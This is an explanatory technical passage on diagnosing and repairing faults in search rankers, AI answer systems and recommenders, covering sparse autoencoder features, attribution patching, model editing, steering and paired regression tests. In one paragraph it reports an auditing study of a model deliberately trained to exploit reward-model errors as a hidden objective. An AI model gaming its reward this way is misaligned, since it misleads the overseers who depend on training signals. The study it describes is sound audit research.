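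If a retriever scores a page by multiplying its embedding entry by entry with the query's and adding up, the score splits into one part for each feature:

$$q\cdot\hat h=q\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i\,(q\cdot w_i)$$

Here *q* is the query's embedding and *w*ᵢ is feature *i*'s column in the decoder matrix. An engineer can then compare two pages feature by feature, much as Google's tool compares them signal by signal.

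To name each feature, Park and colleagues had a language model describe what the passages that activated it most had in common. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", with a value of 5.80, followed by one about income at 1.62.

They searched with the rewritten embeddings in place of the originals to find out how much the rewriting loses. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten. They also checked how often the relevant passage was in the top 1,000, and calculated nDCG on a second test set.

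| Embeddings | Mean reciprocal rank | Found in top 1,000 | nDCG, top ten | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.411 | 98.6% | 0.714 | – |
| Rewritten, *k* = 32 | 0.328 | 96.4% | 0.589 | 85.9% |
| Rewritten, *k* = 128 | 0.371 | 98.0% | 0.664 | 76.4% |

With 32 features per text (*k* = 32), the retriever still found almost all the relevant passages, but its mean reciprocal rank fell by a fifth. Raising *k* to 128 halved that loss but made the features less clear. In the intruder test, a language model had to pick, from a set of ten, the one passage that did not activate a given feature, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

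The loss is greatest among the top few results, whose order an auditor would most like explained. The features may explain well why a page ranked in the top 1,000, but its narrow lead over the second-place page could depend on the part of the embedding that the rewriting discards. Before trusting a comparison of the two pages' features, the engineer should check that the rewritten embeddings rank the pages in the same order as the originals did.

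Park and colleagues also tested the descriptions on people. Given a passage's features, annotators picked it out from nine others 94.3% of the time. That was probably easy, since the other nine were chosen at random and the topic alone would often be enough. Annotators also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher, with 90% to 94% accuracy. They could have guessed many of these rankings from the passages themselves.

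In the most interesting pairs, SimLM had placed a passage not marked as relevant in its top 1,000 and left the relevant one out. Annotators predicted this order 92.1% of the time, although judging by relevance alone would have led them to predict the opposite. This suggests the features can help explain a retriever's mistakes.

An operator could also build a retriever that uses only these features. Park and colleagues scored passages with a version of the BM25 formula that used features in place of words. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.368, twice that of ordinary BM25 and about 10% below SimLM's. Each page's ranking score is the sum of its feature scores, so those scores fully account for the difference between two pages' ranking scores. The features' names can still be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that sparse autoencoders find incomplete sets of features that depend on the training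 data.

### Errors in fast approximations to patching

Patching every head in TAS-B takes 72 runs per pair of pages. The language models in Li and Subramani's study have up to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main component of a transformer layer), and up to 350,208 neurons in the MLP blocks. For models this large, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient.

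Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed when the estimate fails. If a patch changes an activation from *a* to *a* + δ and *M* is the model's output, the true effect is

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\underbrace{\nabla M\cdot\delta}_{\text{fast estimate}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta}_{\text{main error}}+\text{remainder}$$

where *H* measures how the gradient itself changes. Suppose *M* is 4*a* − *a*² and a patch moves *a* from 0 to 3. The gradient at 0 is 4, so the fast estimate is 12, but the true effect is only 3. The main error term is −9, and adding it gives the right answer.

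The study found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched component. Corrections based on the component alone therefore fail, and one left errors of more than 750%. Calculating the main error term for the whole network takes about three times as much computation as a single gradient calculation. In a model with 8 billion parameters, doing this in five small steps cut the error by up to 82%.

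They also propose dividing the size of the main error term by the size of the fast estimate. The result is 0.75 in the example, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. An operator can screen all components with the fast method and correct only those with high values. They tested language models, not rankers, and patched one component at a time, so their results don't cover components that matter only in combination.

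### Unstable circuits and misleading scores

A circuit is a small set of components that produces a behaviour. To be useful for a repair, a task's circuit should be similar across examples and different from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attributions. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the examples.

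| Circuit made of | Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 78% to 89% | 0.7 to 5.4 points |
| Neurons | About 4% | 27 to 29 points |

The ranges come from two attribution methods. Circuits made of whole components were consistent, but disabling another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as disabling the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but changed from one example to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested on one model, behaved much like neurons. If an operator found a circuit for "without" and changed it, the repair might therefore damage unrelated queries or fail to carry over to the next query.

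The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits. Researchers score a circuit by keeping its components, replacing the signals from the rest of the model, and measuring how closely the output matches the full model's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and checked whether the higher-scoring one also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. Some pairs came from small models built to contain a known mechanism.

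The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits that four automated methods had found in ordinary language models. The error rate depended heavily on the replacement signals. For circuits that the researchers made by altering a published one, tested on a year-comparison task, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros.

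In one of the purpose-built models, when the surrounding signals were replaced with zeros, an altered version of the known mechanism scored better than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons. These higher-scoring altered versions matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues argue that replacing the surrounding signals puts a circuit in unnatural conditions, so the score partly reflects how well the circuit tolerates them. Restoring some of the original signals in 100 selected cases corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

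The test on new prompts also replaces outside signals, so it is an imperfect measure of the truth. But the results are a good reason to repeat any circuit analysis with more than one kind of replacement. The operator should also test the circuit on fresh queries before changing the model.

### Finding a fault nobody has pointed out

Most of these methods require someone to suspect a problem first. Attribution explains a result that someone has already questioned, an axiom test needs a rule to check, and patching needs two inputs that differ in the suspected cause. Sparse autoencoders need less guidance. An operator could look for features that are much more common in pages graders marked as bad than in good pages. This might reveal a feature for product advertisements even if nobody had complained about shops.

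Such a search will also produce false alarms. The larger of Park and colleagues' feature-based retrievers uses 18,679 features, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 930 of them by chance. The operator would have to check the flagged features on a second sample of pages, then change them in the model to see whether the ranking improves.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested whether auditors could find an unknown fault in a language model. Researchers trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then looked for problems without knowing about this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

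This is evidence that deeper access helps, but not that analysing internal activations made the difference. The successful teams could also search the training data, which might have revealed the objective by itself. Four teams are too few to estimate how often either kind of audit succeeds.

An operator could run a similar test on a re-ranker by training several copies with different planted faults, such as a preference for pages that mention a price, and leaving some copies unaltered. One group of teams would get only queries and results, a second would also get the weights, and a third would get the training data but not the weights. The operator could use the unaltered copies to measure how often each group reports a fault that isn't there.

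## Correcting the system

An operator that has found the cause of a bad result can usually choose between a small repair and a large one. If the re-ranking model puts a herbicide advertisement first for "remove weeds without chemicals", the operator could remove the advertisement from its index the same afternoon, but another herbicide page would probably take its place. Retraining the model to recognise "without" might correct the results for thousands of queries that nobody has examined, but it could take weeks and make other results worse.

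The table lists eight repairs, roughly from the most local to the most general. The last two directly change a model's internals. The times are rough estimates and don't include testing.

| Repair | Time | What it affects | Undoing it | Usual side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or remove a source | Hours to days | Results that use that page | Easy | Copies of the page remain |
| Withhold answers | Hours | A class of queries | Easy | Users lose good answers too |
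| Add a re-ranking rule | Days | The order of retrieved pages | Easy | Less relevant pages move up |
| Change a signal's weight or threshold | Days to weeks | Every ranking that uses the signal | Hard once site owners have adapted | Unrelated queries change |
| Change the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | Every answer | Easy | The model applies them where they don't fit |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Possibly every output | Easy if the old weights still exist | Good results get worse |
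| Edit a fact in the weights | Minutes per fact | One fact, in theory | Easy if the old weights still exist | Related facts stay wrong and others change |
| Steer internal features | Hours, after some training | Every output while it is on | Easy | Accuracy or fluency falls |

### Correcting a source or withholding an answer

Suppose an answer system tells people to keep pets off a treated lawn for 24 hours because a retailer's page has the wrong number. The operator can ask the retailer to correct the page and then crawl it again. If the retailer doesn't reply, the operator can remove the page from the index, or keep it in the ordinary results and stop the answer system from using it. The last option does the least damage, since the page may be good on other subjects. None of these steps affects other websites that have copied the number.

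The operator withholds answers using a classifier, a program that decides whether a query belongs to a class that should get only ordinary results. The rarer bad answers are, the more good answers the classifier removes for each bad one it prevents. Suppose 300 of 10,000 queries would get a bad answer, and the classifier catches 80% of these but also blocks 5% of the others. It prevents 240 bad answers and removes 485 good ones, or about two good answers for each bad one.

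### Google's repairs to AI Overviews in May 2024

In May 2024, shortly after launching AI Overviews across the United States, Google had to explain why the overviews had repeated satirical advice about eating rocks and a forum joke about putting glue on pizza. Google traced the first error to a "data void", a topic with little good material. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. In a small number of other cases, the system had misread a page.

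Google made more than a dozen changes and described some of them. It limited satire and humour in overviews, and it limited user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. These two repairs address a cause of the errors by keeping bad sources away from the model. They don't make the model any better at recognising a joke, so a satirical article on a serious company's website could still end up in an overview. The second repair can also exclude useful material from forums, which Google calls a great source of first-hand information.

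Google also improved its detection of nonsensical queries, stopped showing overviews for queries where they had proved less helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. These changes mostly hid bad answers without fixing their cause. The hidden overviews that Hu and colleagues found a year later show that the system was still generating bad answers. Withholding an overview was still the right response to the rocks query, because the system had no good page to answer from.

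The company said it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. It did remove individual overviews that broke its content policies, which hides each bad overview but leaves the cause in place. For cases where the system misread pages, the company mentioned both algorithm improvements and removals but didn't say which it had used for which error.

Later audits give some idea of which changes lasted. Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that overviews cited user-generated content much less often than ordinary results linked to it, which fits the limit Google described. The Artemis II error in the same study suggests that Google had not eliminated misreading. The health restrictions can't have been very broad by September 2026, when Agnoli and colleagues got an overview for nearly all their health questions.

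Google's only evidence for the overall quality of AI Overviews was its statement that they were about as accurate as featured snippets in its own tests. 9to5Google's *Google explains AI Overviews' viral mistakes and updates, defends accuracy* notes that Google shared no supporting data. Google did report policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, but that figure counts harmful or obscene content, so it is not an error rate.

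### What a minimum-exposure rule costs

A re-ranking rule reorders a finished list without changing the scores behind it. Suppose five pages about lawn weeds, A to E, have grades of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 on the scale from 0 to 3. A, B and C come from shops, and D and E come from charities. The charities get 28% of the exposure under nDCG's position weights. The operator adds a rule that guarantees them a minimum share and picks the most relevant order that satisfies the rule.

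| Minimum for charities | Order | Charities' exposure | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A B C D E | 28% | 1.000 |
| 30% | A B D C E | 30% | 1.000 |
| 35% | A D B E C | 36% | 0.958 |
| 40% | D A B C E | 47% | 0.863 |

The 30% minimum doesn't lower nDCG, because C and D are equally good and either can go first. A 40% minimum lowers it sharply. No order gives the charities exactly 40%, so one of their pages has to take first place from a better one. The operator could reduce this loss by applying the minimum to the average over many searches. Using the third order in three out of five searches and the fourth in the other two would give the charities just over 40% on average, with an average nDCG of 0.92.

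Researchers have built several such rules for recommender systems, which choose items such as films for a user. *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) compares a few of them. One, FA\*IR, requires a minimum proportion of less popular items in the first two results, the first three, and so on down the list, with some allowance for chance. Ahmadov and Mansoury used it to select each list of ten from 250 candidates.

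The rule addresses the cause if the charities' pages were as good as the shops' and ranked low because the system sorted strictly on tiny differences in score. If the model scores every charity's page too low, the rule hides the fault, which will persist wherever the rule doesn't apply.

### Correcting a signal that feeds on itself

Sometimes the operator can correct the signal that distorted the ranking. In interview notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Pandu Nayak described an early Google signal that compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Because clicks depend partly on position, the signal reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer then developed a version that accounted for position.

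The notes don't give the formula, but a simple version would divide a page's click rate by the average rate for its position. Suppose users click the first result 30% of the time on average and the second 15%. If 27% click page A in first place and 18% click page B in second, A has the higher raw click rate. The corrected values are 0.27/0.30 = 0.9 for A and 0.18/0.15 = 1.2 for B, so B is the better page by this measure.

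Old data can delay the benefit of a correction. Another of Google's signals, Navboost, counts clicks on each page for each query over the last 13 months. If an operator used such a signal without correcting it for position, a page that had wrongly ranked first would keep benefiting from those clicks for up to a year after losing that position. The operator would have to discount the old clicks as well.

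Recommenders can apply a similar correction for popularity. One method in Ahmadov and Mansoury's comparison divides each item's score by 1 + αρ, where α is a value the operator chooses and ρ is the item's popularity as a fraction of the most popular item's. If α is 1, the most popular item loses half its score, while an item with a tenth of its popularity loses 9%. The method penalises popular items whether or not a given user would like them.

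Changing a signal also changes what people publish. When phones became common, Google told website developers that it would favour mobile-friendly sites in searches from mobile devices. This influence on publishers can be a benefit, but it makes the change hard to reverse, because site owners have spent money adapting to it. Google also retires signals that perform badly or become less useful as the web changes, so even a good correction may not last.

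### The query about whether the Holocaust happened

In one case from the same notes, local and general repairs would have had very different effects. According to press reports, Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" led to a Holocaust denier. Nayak said only that Google had "innovated" so that reliable, high-quality results appeared first.

Removing the site would have corrected the reported result, but another denial page could have replaced it, and the site might still have ranked well for a reworded query. A more general repair would give quality more influence. Deniers write pages about that exact question, while a museum's history of the Holocaust may never ask it, so the denial page can win on topicality. Suppose the denial page scores 9 for topicality and 2 for quality, the museum's page scores 5 and 8, and the ranking formula is

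$$\text{score}=\ln(\text{topicality})+w\,\ln(\text{quality})$$

With *w* at 0.4, the denial page leads by 2.47 to 2.44, but at 0.5 the museum leads by 2.65 to 2.54. Raising *w* for all searches would also favour large institutions over hobbyists who know more about lawns, so the operator might raise it only for topics where false information does serious harm. The operator would then need a classifier to recognise those topics.

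Nayak also used the query to show that a rule that helps one search can harm another. Varied results are useful for "Michael Jordan", a name several well-known people share, but a rule that promoted different viewpoints would put denial back near the top of the results for "did the Holocaust occur".

Google addressed the cause if it gave reliable sources more weight, but only hid a symptom if it demoted one site. Nayak seems to describe a general change but doesn't say what it was, and Google's position in the lawsuit gave him a reason to present the repair as sophisticated. An outside auditor could try to tell which change Google made by rewording the query and asking about other atrocities that people deny.

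### New instructions and retraining

Operators can correct an answer system, but not most rankers, by adding an instruction to the text the model receives, such as "If sources disagree about a waiting time, give the longest one." This requires no training, and the operator can delete the instruction if it causes trouble. But the model receives the instruction with every question, so it may also apply it to unrelated ones, such as questions about cooking times.

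*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with retraining on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary requests. A model judge gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

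Instructions averaged 0.89, while three kinds of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. Nearly all the difference came from the larger model, where instructions scored 1.07 and no kind of fine-tuning scored above 0.78. On the smaller model, the best kind of fine-tuning did about as well as instructions. The fine-tuned models were trained on only 72 examples of each concept, so the study doesn't show that instructions would beat a large retraining effort.

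A typical re-ranker takes no instructions, so the operator would have to retrain it to correct the herbicide fault. The new examples should come in pairs, such as "remove weeds with chemicals", where the herbicide page is the better result, and "remove weeds without chemicals", where the hand-weeding guide is better. If every example concerned herbicides, the model might learn to rank herbicide pages low for any query, so the operator should include other subjects, such as recipes without eggs. The operator should also mix in many of the original examples so that the model doesn't lose what it learned from them.

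The amount of data may not be the main obstacle to retraining, since Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month of searches. Retraining a bi-encoder also requires the operator to recompute the embedding of every document in the index. An operator that keeps the previous weights can go back to them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025.

### Editing a fact in the weights

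Retraining a model to change one fact seems wasteful, so researchers looked for ways to edit the stored fact directly. The best-known early method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They used a form of activation patching to find where GPT models recall facts about a subject, and located much of the recall in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

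ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in such a block as a lookup table. The matrix multiplies a list of numbers *k*, the key, which stands for the subject, and produces another list, the value, which carries what the model recalls about it. To change a fact, the editor computes the subject's key *k*\*, searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model state the new fact, and then changes *W* just enough to turn one into the other. In a simplified form, the new matrix is

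$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,k^{*\mathsf T}}{k^{*\mathsf T}k^*}$$

The side effects follow from the formula. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$W'k-Wk=(v^*-Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\mathsf T}k}{k^{*\mathsf T}k^*}$$

Suppose an operator changes the waiting time for one weedkiller from 24 to 48 hours, and the fraction on the right is 0.3 for a similar product. That product's output moves by 30% of the full change, which may be enough to alter what the model writes about it. ROME reduces this spillover by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text, but it can't eliminate it for similar subjects, and the small changes add up after a thousand edits.

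The formula also suggests why related facts may stay wrong. The edit applies to the product's key, so it may not affect a question that starts from something else, such as "Which weedkillers need two days?" The *RippleEdits* benchmark tests whether an edited model also gets the consequences of the edit right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results on 100 edits for models that write by filling in hidden words instead of working from left to right. After editing, LLaDA got 33% of the logical consequences right and Dream got 50%. These figures come from only nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, too few to support a conclusion about editing in general.

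The evidence on repeated edits is stronger. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested methods on up to 1,000 edits made one after another in the same model, under more realistic conditions than earlier evaluations. One dataset contained only questions that all the models had answered wrongly before editing. On average, the methods made the model give the new answer only 9.3% of the time. The exception was FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%. The researchers stopped at 1,000 edits because existing methods get much worse beyond that.

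Supplying the right page is usually a better way to correct an answer system than changing the model. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, one model usually gave the number in the passages it was shown, even when it could state a different one from memory. An operator can also update a page without changing what the model has learned.

### Steering a recommender

Steering changes a model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights. The operator usually chooses what to change from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, tried this on small transformers that predict the next film or song in a user's history. Although the models were trained without genre labels, one feature matched horror films with a correlation of 0.71. Across film genres, the best feature's correlation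 averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the model's original values.

Steering means setting one feature to a chosen value and letting the model finish its calculation. Raising the science-fiction feature to 2 added several science-fiction films to one user's list, and raising it to 5 filled the whole list with them. For another user, setting the feature to 0 removed only some of the science fiction. Setting it to −2 removed all of it, but the feature never goes below zero by itself.

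With values between −2 and 2, nDCG usually fell by less than 10%. Beyond 5 in either direction, it could fall much further. Steering one genre also moved others. Raising the children's feature reduced drama, thrillers and crime, and raising the fantasy feature brought in more adventure films. A simpler method, a linear probe trained on genre labels, steered about as well on average. The sparse autoencoder's main advantage is therefore that it can find features nobody has labelled, such as one for Japanese animation.

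Popularity bias is a more realistic fault to correct. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method called PopSteer, which corrects a recommender that shows everyone the same popular items. They invented users who had watched only popular films and others who had watched only obscure ones, then compared each feature's activations in the two groups:

$$d_j=\frac{\mu_{j,\text{popular}}-\mu_{j,\text{obscure}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_{j,\text{popular}}^2+\sigma_{j,\text{obscure}}^2\right)}}$$

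Here μ is the feature's average activation in a group and σ its standard deviation. PopSteer lowers features with a positive *d* and raises those with a negative one, by an amount that grows with the size of *d*. As a comparison, the researchers added random noise to the same number of features. They measured bias with the Gini index, which is 0 if every item is recommended equally often and approaches 1 if a few items make up nearly all recommendations.

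| Dataset and change | nDCG | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, no steering | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| MovieLens, half the features steered | 0.117 | 0.732 |
| MovieLens, all features steered | 0.111 (−5%) | 0.668 (−11%) |
| MovieLens, noise in all features | 0.111 (−5%) | 0.739 (−1%) |
| Last.fm, no steering | 0.625 | 0.586 |
| Last.fm, half the features steered | 0.613 (−2%) | 0.488 (−17%) |
| Last.fm, all features steered | 0.604 (−3%) | 0.483 (−18%) |
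| Last.fm, noise in all features | 0.602 (−4%) | 0.588 (no gain) |

On Last.fm, a music dataset, steering half the features removed nearly all the bias that the method could remove, with a little over half the accuracy loss of steering them all. On MovieLens, steering the first half of the features didn't reduce accuracy but removed little bias.

Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) repeated the test on MovieLens, beer reviews and restaurant reviews, allowing an nDCG loss of at most 10%. Steering generally removed more bias than noise or the same adjustments to randomly chosen features. On MovieLens, steering lowered the Gini index to 0.66, compared with 0.74 for random features.

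The results on the Yelp restaurant data were weaker. Two re-ranking methods removed more bias than PopSteer but lost more accuracy. At the strictest setting for choosing features, random features gave a slightly lower Gini index than the chosen ones (0.823 against 0.825), an exception to the paper's claim that the method did better on every dataset. However, some PopSteer settings raised nDCG by about 2.5%. Lowering the features for popular items damaged accuracy sooner than raising those for obscure items, so an operator should try raising features first.

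All these tests used old records, not live users. A recommendation counted as correct if it matched the item a person later chose, and people often choose popular items because a system or a friend showed them those items. The measured loss of accuracy may therefore be larger than the loss users would notice.

### The dispute over steering language models

A recommender of this kind takes no written instructions, so the main alternatives to steering are re-ranking rules and retraining. With a language model, written instructions are another alternative. On AxBench, steering with sparse autoencoders averaged 0.17 out of 2. A simpler method scored 0.24. It subtracts the model's average internal values on texts without a concept from those on texts with it, then adds the difference back in. Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind instructions and fine-tuning, but noted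 that poor feature labels might explain part of the result.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Some features detect a pattern in what the model reads, while others affect what it writes, and few do both. A feature that responds to the word "primary" may have no useful effect on the output, and turning it up far enough makes the model repeat "school" over and over. Arad and colleagues gave each feature an output score for how strongly it promotes its own words, then discarded features with low scores. These are the results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

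| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, best features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement their paper claims holds only against the scores of Wu and colleagues. Compared with the paper's own scores for all features, selecting features improved the result by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. Discarding features also appears to discard the concepts that went with them, while the other methods had to handle every concept. An operator who needs to correct a particular fault can't substitute one that is easier to steer.

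In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features using the tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums and chose a steering strength for each feature. For several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, although that score came from a different set of concepts. Instructions still did better than steering, despite the subtitle's claim that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

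It is still hard to tell in advance which features will steer a model well, and interpretability is a poor guide. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders and found a Kendall's tau of 0.30 between an autoencoder's interpretability and its steering performance. This means the more interpretable of two autoencoders was better for steering only about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared among the features that steered best. The researchers' own method selects features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and it improved steering scores by 53% compared with selecting by output score.

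*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which features would be easy to steer from the autoencoder's weights alone, but the predictions were weaker in deep layers. A Google DeepMind team reported negative results on practical tasks in a 2025 update and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority (cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026).

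The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sides find that instructions work best on this benchmark, and they differ mainly on whether sparse autoencoders come close to fine-tuning when someone chooses the features well. The benchmark also tests a task operators rarely need, which is adding a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge to a reply. Making a model stop confusing 24 hours with 48 without changing its other answers is a different task. Until someone tests steering on real faults, operators of answer systems should try instructions first.

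### Matching the repair to the fault

If a bad answer could hurt someone, the operator should hide it at once and look for the cause afterwards. But once complaints stop, nobody may return to the cause. The last column below lists repairs that would stop a complaint without fixing the fault.

| Fault | Repair that addresses the cause | Repair that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| A page contains a false statement | Correct or remove the page | Withhold the answer |
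| No reliable page exists | Withhold the answer until one does | Remove unreliable pages one by one |
| Retrieval misses a good page | Improve query rewriting or retrain the retriever | Insert the page by hand for one query |
| A signal rewards position or popularity | Change how the system calculates the signal | Demote individual pages |
| Tiny score differences give one group most of the exposure | Add a minimum-exposure rule | Remove a few of that group's pages |
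| A re-ranker ignores "without" | Retrain it on contrasting pairs | Remove the herbicide advertisement |
| A model ignores or misreads a retrieved page | Change its instructions, then retrain if that fails | Withhold answers to the affected queries |
| A model repeats an outdated fact from memory | Supply a current page, and edit the weights only as a last resort | Withhold answers on the topic |
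| A recommender has learned to favour popular items | Retrain it, or steer the features responsible | Reserve a few places for obscure items |

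## Testing whether a correction worked

Suppose an operator has retrained its re-ranking model, and the hand-weeding guide now comes first for "remove weeds without chemicals". An engineer could have produced the same result by pinning the guide to the top for that one query. To find out whether the fault is gone, the operator can run five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

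| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the reported query | A repair that never took effect | Every other query |
| Try paraphrases and neighbouring cases | A repair that is too narrow or too broad | Damage to unrelated queries |
| Re-run a regression set | Damage to kinds of query in the set | Anything nobody put in the set |
| Test on a fraction of users | Effects on current queries and on behaviour | Rare harms, and errors that users don't notice or even like |
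| Monitor after release | Faults that appear only at full scale or over time | Harm done before anyone notices |

### The reported query and its neighbours

A pass on the reported query is weak evidence that a correction worked. The correction may have fixed only that query, or the query may have passed by chance. People report a query because it failed, and one that fails only sometimes will often pass the next time, even if nobody has changed anything.

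The new result may also contain a new mistake, which a test that checks only for the original error would miss. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about false claims just before and after publishing articles that debunked them. Before one article appeared, Grok repeated the false claim that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass". Afterwards, Grok dropped that claim but said wrongly that Mamdani was not the mayor.

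Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer API, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The objection is reasonable, since an API may not match the consumer product. However, Google ran its own test after Full Fact contacted it, so the test can't show what users saw earlier.

Paraphrases of the failed query, such as "get rid of dandelions, no herbicide", show whether the repair is too narrow. The tests should also include similar queries for which the old result was right, such as "remove weeds with chemicals", to catch a repair that goes too far. Someone who didn't work on the repair should write these queries, preferably before it is ready. Even if 20 paraphrases all pass, the failure rate for such queries could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

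An outside auditor can test whether a correction extends beyond the reported queries by withholding some of the failing ones. The auditor divides the failing queries at random, sends half to the operator, and later re-runs them all. If 80% of the disclosed queries now pass but only 25% of the withheld ones do, the operator has mostly corrected individual queries. Chance recoveries can't explain the gap, because they are equally likely in both halves.

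### A paired test on 1,000 queries

To check whether a correction damaged other results, the operator re-runs a regression set, a fixed set of queries used after every change. The set should include past complaints, queries where a mistake would be dangerous, and a random sample from the logs. The operator might, for example, grade the results of 1,000 queries before and after the correction.

| | Good after | Bad after |
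|---|---|---|
| Good before | 815 | 35 |
| Bad before | 60 | 90 |

The repair fixed 60 bad results and broke 35 good ones, so the number of bad results fell from 150 to 125. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 905 queries whose grade didn't change. If the repair made no overall difference, each of the other 95 would be as likely to get worse as to get better. The test statistic is

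$$\chi^2=\frac{(60-35)^2}{60+35}=\frac{625}{95}=6.58$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The estimated improvement is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 4.4. Using the same queries both times makes the test more sensitive. If the operator had found 150 bad results in one sample of 1,000 queries and 125 in a separate sample of 1,000, p would be about 0.10.

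A person still has to read the 35 broken results one by one, because the test gives every query equal weight. One error might be a slightly worse mower review in first place, and another might be an answer that two weedkillers are safe to mix when they aren't, which sixty better lawn results don't make up for. The 35 may also share a cause. If 20 of them are for queries like "grass that grows without sun", the model may have learned to treat every "without" as a warning about chemicals, which the engineer can correct by adding examples. The person reading the results should not know which version produced each one.

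A regression set also becomes less reliable over time. Some of its grades become wrong as facts change. If engineers try many repairs on it, a useless one may pass by chance, so the operator should test the chosen repair again on queries that nobody used to select it.

### Changes that cancel out

Some of the 35 may be unrelated to the repair, because an answer system's output varies from run to run. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) measured this variation in a system whose index grew from one part of a web collection to seven, while the model and its instructions stayed the same. The system answered 400 questions twice with each index. Answers from different indexes disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but answers from the same index disagreed 10.9% of the time. Comparing only one answer from each index would have overstated the effect of the larger index by about a factor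 of two.

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points because 34 gains offset most of the 46 losses in 800 comparisons. McNemar's test would not have found this drop significant, even if all the comparisons are treated as independent (statistic 1.8, p ≈ 0.18). Yet on 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small index and a different one both times with the large index. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it switched from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*, a different ship.

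On 35 of those 40 questions, none of the answers matched the benchmark's, so the change could not affect the accuracy score. That score is crude because it required an exact match, and a long answer containing the right name could fail. Ning doesn't claim that the changes were harmful, but advises operators to review by hand any that could have serious effects. On a second set of 200 questions, only five answers switched this way, so the rate depends heavily on the questions.

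For the lawn repair, the operator could run the 95 changed queries several times under each version. The queries whose results differ between versions every time deserve attention first.

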